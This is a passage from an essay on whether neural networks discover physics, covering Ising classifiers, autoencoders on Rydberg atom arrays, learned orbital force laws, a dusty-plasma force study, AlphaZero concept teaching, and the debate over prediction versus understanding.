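Researchers use the word "discovery" for several kinds of machine-learning result. Sometimes a network recovers a known law, which tests the method but adds nothing to physics, and sometimes it leads to a shorter description of behaviour that existing theory already implies. Results that surprise physicists are rarer. The networks that helped with the hidden order of URu₂Si₂ did none of these things, since researchers used them only to choose between two possibilities already derived from symmetry.

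### A network that added up the arrows

In 2017 Juan Carrasquilla and Roger Melko trained a small network on simulated snapshots of the Ising model on a square grid. They labelled each snapshot hot or cold, depending on whether its temperature was above or below Onsager's critical value. The trained network classified most new snapshots correctly and gave the two labels equal probability very close to the critical temperature. It also located the transition on a triangular grid, though it had trained only on square ones. To find out how, Carrasquilla and Melko analysed by hand a version with three neurons and found that it was in effect adding up the spins, which gives the magnetization.

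This was a rediscovery, and the labels made it fairly easy. To label the data, someone had to know beforehand that there are two phases and where the transition between them occurs. A physicist studying an unfamiliar material may not know either.

### From snapshots to a formula

De Schoulepnikoff, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) used unlabelled data in *Discovering quantum phenomena with Interpretable Machine Learning*. Their first data set came from a 2021 experiment on a square grid of atoms. A laser can excite each atom into a Rydberg state, in which one electron is very far from the nucleus. Rydberg atoms interact so strongly that close neighbours cannot both be excited, which makes the excited atoms form patterns such as a checkerboard. The experimenters varied the grid spacing and the laser frequency, and took a snapshot of which atoms were excited at the end of each run.

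The researchers began with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that a computer trains together. The encoder turns a snapshot into five numbers. The decoder gets only these numbers and calculates how likely each atom is to be excited, given the atoms before it in a fixed order. For each number the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random value from that range. Training minimizes

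misfit of the decoder + β × (sum of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) over the five numbers),

where β was 0.45. The sum is a price for passing on information. A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every snapshot costs nothing and is pure noise. Passing on a value of 1 with a precision of 0.1 costs 2.3, or about 1 after multiplying by β, so it pays only if the misfit falls by more than that.

Training therefore shows how many numbers the snapshots require, and here two of the five stayed in use. The researchers plotted both against the grid spacing and laser frequency. One number separated most of the known phases. The other distinguished a striped phase and an unexpected patch that an earlier machine-learning study had missed, within the region where atoms order only along the edges of the grid. The decoder's probabilities gave a clue to the patch's nature. They showed that as the system moved from the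 empty phase into the ordered ones, excited atoms appeared first at the corners, then along the edges and finally in the interior.

Next came symbolic regression. The researchers looked for a formula that is positive inside the patch and negative in the edge-ordered region around it. Because of what they had seen at the corners, they allowed only products of two atoms within the block of four at each corner. The search returned

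f = x₁x₄ + 2x₂x₃,

where x₁ stands for the state of the corner atom, x₂ and x₃ for its two neighbours, and x₄ for the atom diagonally across. The formula compares atoms that lie diagonally from each other, which are in the same state in a checkerboard pattern. It was also positive in two phases that the search had not included, one of them the full checkerboard. The researchers excluded these by subtracting a term for correlations between neighbours along the edges and in the interior.

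People chose the patch, the comparison region, the atoms, the type of term and the final correction. De Schoulepnikoff and colleagues acknowledge that the user supplies such constraints, partly from prior knowledge, and find that the constraints make the formulas more stable and easier to interpret. This is still much less help than Carrasquilla and Melko's labels provided, because nobody had given the autoencoder any indication that the patch existed.

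The corner pattern probably does not count as new physics. The researchers consider it natural, because physicists already knew that order in these arrays starts at the boundary, and the boundary has its greatest effect at the corners. A phase in Landau's sense also has to fill the bulk of a material. In a grid of 16 by 16 atoms, the four corner blocks contain 6% of the atoms, but in one of 1,000 by 1,000 they contain practically none. The pattern is a real feature of small arrays that people had overlooked, and existing theory can accommodate it.

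Compression worked better in their second example, a simulated chain of 15 quantum spins. The autoencoder again showed an unexpected region. Symbolic regression first assigned a coefficient to each of the 105 pairs of spins, and a further search replaced all of these with one function of the distance r between two spins:

g(r) = −0.20 + 0.07/(r − 0.95).

This is 1.2 for neighbours and between −0.13 and −0.20 for all other pairs. A physicist can recognise these values as a competition between short-range agreement and long-range disagreement, which produces clusters of aligned spins in other systems. The researchers looked for such clusters and found that long ones were more common in this region. They then did calculations for chains of 45 and 75 spins. The region shrank in one direction and the signal weakened, so they suspect that the signal comes from the short length of the original chain.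 The formula had led them to a test within the same study, which suggested that they had not found a new phase.

In a third system, with two kinds of particle that repel each other, one of the numbers varied within a single phase as the strength of the repulsion changed. A quantity that an autoencoder keeps is therefore not always an order parameter, and someone has to work out what it is.

The method also depends on measuring the right thing. De Schoulepnikoff and colleagues point out that no learning procedure can find a quantity that the data do not contain, and they name superconductivity as a case where it is still difficult to choose what to measure. Ginzburg and Landau postulated ψ without any measurement that showed it directly.

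### Newton's law from planetary positions

Planets are a convenient test for learning force laws because the correct law is already known. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of positions from a NASA database, recorded at half-hour intervals, for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all.

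Their network has a node for each body and a connection for each of the 465 pairs. For every pair, the same set of weights calculates a vector from the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body. The program applies this vector to one body and its opposite to the other, then divides the sum of the vectors on each body by that body's number to get its acceleration. The researchers had built in Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) and third law (action equals reaction), so the vectors had to act as forces and the numbers as masses. Training only had to find how the force depends on the masses and the distance.

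The trained network predicted accelerations with an error of around 0.2%. A symbolic regression program then tried more than 100 million formulas for the force, and scored them by how much accuracy they gained for their extra length. The best was

**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³,

where **r** is the displacement and r its length. This is Newton's law, since the size of the force is GM₁M₂/r².

The formula was more accurate than the network it came from. Orbits calculated with the network drifted from the true ones after several months, while those from the formula stayed close for longer. Replacing the network with the formula and refitting the masses reduced their average error from 9.1% to 1.6%. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly move anything else, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so it can only be found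 from the body's pull on others.

Lemos and colleagues present their result as a rediscovery that validates the method. The test was easier than it sounds, because NASA calculates the positions in its database by fitting a gravitational model to telescope, radar and spacecraft measurements. The data therefore already followed the law with very little noise.

### A network that predicted orbits without the law

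In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used far more data and far less physics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots. The network had 109 million constants. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network predicted the next bin much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would be perfect.

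To find out whether the network had picked up Newton's mechanics along the way, they trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. For our own solar system they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points. Someone who knew Newton's law would need no more than that, but the network's forces at the other points were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression to its answers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was

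F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)),

which does not contain the distance at all. A simple model that received the true positions, velocities and masses gave Newton's law in every sample, so the task itself was feasible. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a patchwork of rules that fit particular tasks and do not carry over.

The R² is also less impressive than it looks. A value of 0.9999 only requires the typical error to be 1% of the spread of the positions. The simulated planets orbit up to 42 AU from their star, so that is more than a tenth of an AU. In half of the simulations, one step was a week. In a week gravity shifts the Earth by only about 0.015 AU from where it would be if it simply repeated its previous step, roughly the width of one bin. A network could get many of these weekly predictions nearly right while getting the force wrong. (The other simulations used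 steps of six months, where this shortcut fails.)

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a more specific cause in the bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, which start out random, so two neighbouring bins initially have no more in common than two distant ones. The network has to learn from data which positions are close together, and Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. Points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, a network cannot calculate a force that depends on distance.

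They therefore trained networks on the coordinates themselves, for a single planet around a fixed sun. Small errors now built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding some random noise to the positions during training cured this, and the new networks then predicted orbits better than the ones with bins. But the force still did not appear clearly inside them. What mattered was how many past positions the network could use. Liu and colleagues checked how well a simple weighted sum of the network's internal values could reproduce the force or the dimensions of the ellipse:

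| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse | Error in predicted orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | larger |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | smaller |

The network given 100 positions in effect fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler would have, while the network given two calculated a force, as Newton would have. The Kepler-like network predicted better because a fit to many points averages out the noise. Someone choosing the model with the smallest prediction error would therefore have chosen the one with the less accurate force.

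Restricting the network to recent positions seems to be a stronger assumption than Liu and colleagues suggest when they call it general and minimal. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, so the network had little left to calculate except the acceleration. The choice of two positions also came from knowing that Newton's law involves acceleration. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their check works only for someone who already knows what to look for, and that the network never produces an equation.

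Lemos and colleagues' network was almost certain to represent a force because its design included a place for one. Vafa and colleagues' network could do well on its task without representing a force. Knowing the force is useful mainly for other problems. If a second planet is nearby, for instance, the orbit is no longer an exact ellipse, but one can still add up the forces. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with the right forces would work better in situations outside its training data.

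### Unexpected charges in a dusty plasma

Building in the wrong law can hide a discovery. If the forces in a system are not equal and opposite, a network like that of Lemos and colleagues cannot represent them. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, studied such a system and left the third law out. (The journal version appeared in 2025.)

In the experiment, between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, float in argon plasma, a gas of ions and electrons. Each sphere picks up about 10,000 electrons, so the spheres repel one another. Ions stream downward past them and gather below each sphere in a positively charged wake. The wake of an upper sphere attracts a lower one, but the lower sphere has no comparable effect on the upper, so the forces between the two are unequal. Total momentum is still conserved because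 the ions carry the difference.

A laser and a camera tracked the spheres in three dimensions, and a magnet kept them swirling so that they came near one another at many distances. The researchers assumed that the horizontal acceleration of each sphere has three parts:

acceleration = sum of forces from the other spheres/m + force from the surroundings/m − γ × velocity,

where m is the sphere's mass and γ describes the drag of the gas. One small network calculated each part. The network for the forces between spheres received the distance between two spheres, their heights, and an indicator of each one's size. Heavier spheres float lower, so the average height served as the indicator. The drag network received only this indicator.

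The predicted accelerations had an R² between 0.991 and 0.996 on held-out data. This shows only that the sum of the three parts is right, because errors in the parts could cancel, as they did in Drude's theory. The researchers therefore calculated each sphere's mass both from the drag, which depends on its diameter, and from its interactions with other spheres. The two values agreed well.

The network found the unequal forces. When one of two nearly identical spheres was 0.15 millimetres higher than the other, the force on it at close range was about twice the force on the lower one. When the difference was 0.3 millimetres, the higher sphere attracted the lower one at some distances. Theorists had already predicted both effects, so this part of the study precisely confirmed existing theory.

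The surprises came when Yu and colleagues fitted a standard formula to the network's output for spheres at the same height:

force = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ) e^(−ρ/λ).

Here ρ is the distance and A is proportional to the product of the two charges. The screening length λ is the distance over which the plasma shields one charge from another. Physicists usually treat λ as a property of the plasma alone, but it was up to nearly three times as long for large spheres as for small ones. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the wakes, which the formula leaves out. Physicists had also reported after an earlier experiment that λ grows with particle size.

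Yu and colleagues have no explanation for the charges. Spheres at the same height should reach the same voltage, so their charge should be proportional to their diameter, and therefore to m^(1/3), where m is the mass. The measured power of m ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with the gas pressure. The largest spheres had about four times the mass of the smallest, so they should carry 1.6 times the charge, but a power of 0.80 would give them 3.1 times. Ions collide with gas atoms more often at higher pressure, but this should push the power below one third. The method recovered the correct power from a simulated plasma in which it was exactly one third, which makes an error in the analysis less likely.

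This is the best case here for new physics from a neural network. Emory University (2025), where the team works, announced it as one of relatively few uses of AI to discover new physical laws. Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) reports that it won an award from the journal *PNAS*. "Law" is a strong word for the result, which is a new phenomenological regularity. The power changes with pressure, and theorists still have to find the mechanism.

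Justin Burton, one of the senior researchers, told the university that the method is "not a black box". That is true in a useful sense, although nobody interprets the roughly 2,300 weights of the network for the forces between spheres. The network has only five inputs and one output, so physicists can hold four inputs fixed and plot the force against the fifth. They learned from these curves by comparing them with a formula whose constants already had a physical meaning. The network separated forces that act at the same time, which is difficult to do by hand when every sphere is different.

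### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

In all of these studies, physicists could express the result in quantities they already used, such as force, charge and distance. Grace Huckins considers what happens when they can't, in "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?", an excerpt from the book *The Prediction Revolution* that *MIT Technology Review* published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Huckins warns that even fundamental laws extracted from a network might not advance scientific understanding if people can't make sense of the network's methods and solutions.

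One response is to teach people the network's concepts even where no words exist for them. Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Kim borrowed the idea of a "zone of proximal development" from education research, where it means the range of problems a learner can solve with help but not alone. Four grandmasters solved puzzles built from positions in which AlphaZero used a particular concept, studied the moves it played, and then solved new puzzles on the same concept. They did better on the new puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the moves.

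Huckins notes that it is hard to tell how complete their understanding was. The study had only four players and compared them only before and after, so practice alone could also explain part of the improvement. And the correct answer to each puzzle was the move AlphaZero preferred, so a player could improve by developing a feel for its style.

Chess is also easier than physics in that the players know all the rules and can follow a surprising move until they see what it achieves, whereas someone studying URu₂Si₂ does not know the relevant rules. Still, the experiment tests understanding in a practical way, by checking whether people can handle new cases after the machine's help has stopped. Physicists could use this test without first agreeing on a definition of understanding.

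### Is prediction enough?

Mario Krenn, who researches AI in physics at Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, probably soon. According to Newsroom America, Krenn finds this prospect unacceptable because physicists aim to understand everything from first principles. Krenn calls it the "dystopia of future science" but thinks new tools, perhaps also based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

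Krenn's standard would exclude much of what physicists admire. Landau did not derive his free energy from first principles, yet physicists learned a great deal from it in the twenty-two years before Gor'kov derived its superconducting version. But Krenn's worry does not depend on the standard. Abrikosov found vortices by working out what the Ginzburg–Landau equations imply for a neglected range of κ. If nobody can work with a solution in this way, it may solve the original problem without suggesting what to study next.

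The opposing view is that prediction is often all people need. The Living Library's description of Huckins's book raises the question of whether people should still try to understand the universe if science can improve lives through prediction alone. Its examples are networks that help design new drug candidates or help paralysed people speak again. In physics, BCS theory explains superconductivity but could not predict the critical temperature of a particular metal. An engineer who wants a better magnet might reasonably prefer a network that could predict it, even if nobody understood how the network worked.

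This argument is strongest where people can easily check each prediction. A chemist can make a proposed superconductor and cool it, so a wrong suggestion takes up some laboratory time. The argument is weaker where the check comes too late, or where conditions may have moved outside the training data without anyone noticing. Another difficulty is that nobody could tell from the orbit-predicting networks' scores whether the networks represented a force. Someone who cares only about prediction therefore still has to decide which predictions to test, and may need some theory to do so.

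### Proofs that people can read

By 2026, opaque AI systems often produce results that are not themselves opaque, contrary to a common assumption in this discussion. They write derivations in ordinary mathematical notation, and proofs that a computer program can check line by line. A physicist can follow such a derivation without knowing anything about the weights of the system that wrote it, just as one can follow Gor'kov's derivation without knowing how his brain produced it.

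A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of any material. Heisenberg's derivation of the London equation relied on an unstated assumption that the metal contained no magnetic field at the start. Preparing the derivation for a checker would have usefully forced someone to write this assumption down. But it would still have taken a physicist, or Meissner's experiment, to show that the assumption left out half of the phenomenon.

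A correct proof also doesn't show which of its steps matter. Onsager's 1944 solution of the two-dimensional Ising model was exact, and others could check it. But it didn't explain why carbon dioxide and a magnet should have the same critical exponents, and nobody could extend it to three dimensions. Physicists used a different method 27 years later to show that the exponents depend on the dimension and the symmetry, but not on the shape of the grid.

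When Bogolyubov presented his theory of superconductivity in Moscow, Landau was satisfied only after seeing Cooper's calculation for two electrons. That calculation is inadequate as a theory of superconductivity, but it shows in one line why any attraction, however weak, is enough to bind the electrons into a pair. A checker that looks only for errors would have no reason to prefer it to Bogolyubov's full theory.

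AI systems may well be able to find such simplified arguments too, and perhaps these are the manageable pieces that Krenn has in mind. Readers would then have to judge whether a simple explanation gives the reason for a result or only makes it feel familiar, as Sommerfeld's elliptical orbits did for hydrogen. A physicist could test this in a way suggested by Kim's puzzles, by reading the explanation, changing one assumption, such as the number of dimensions or the range of the forces, and predicting what happens before asking the computer.
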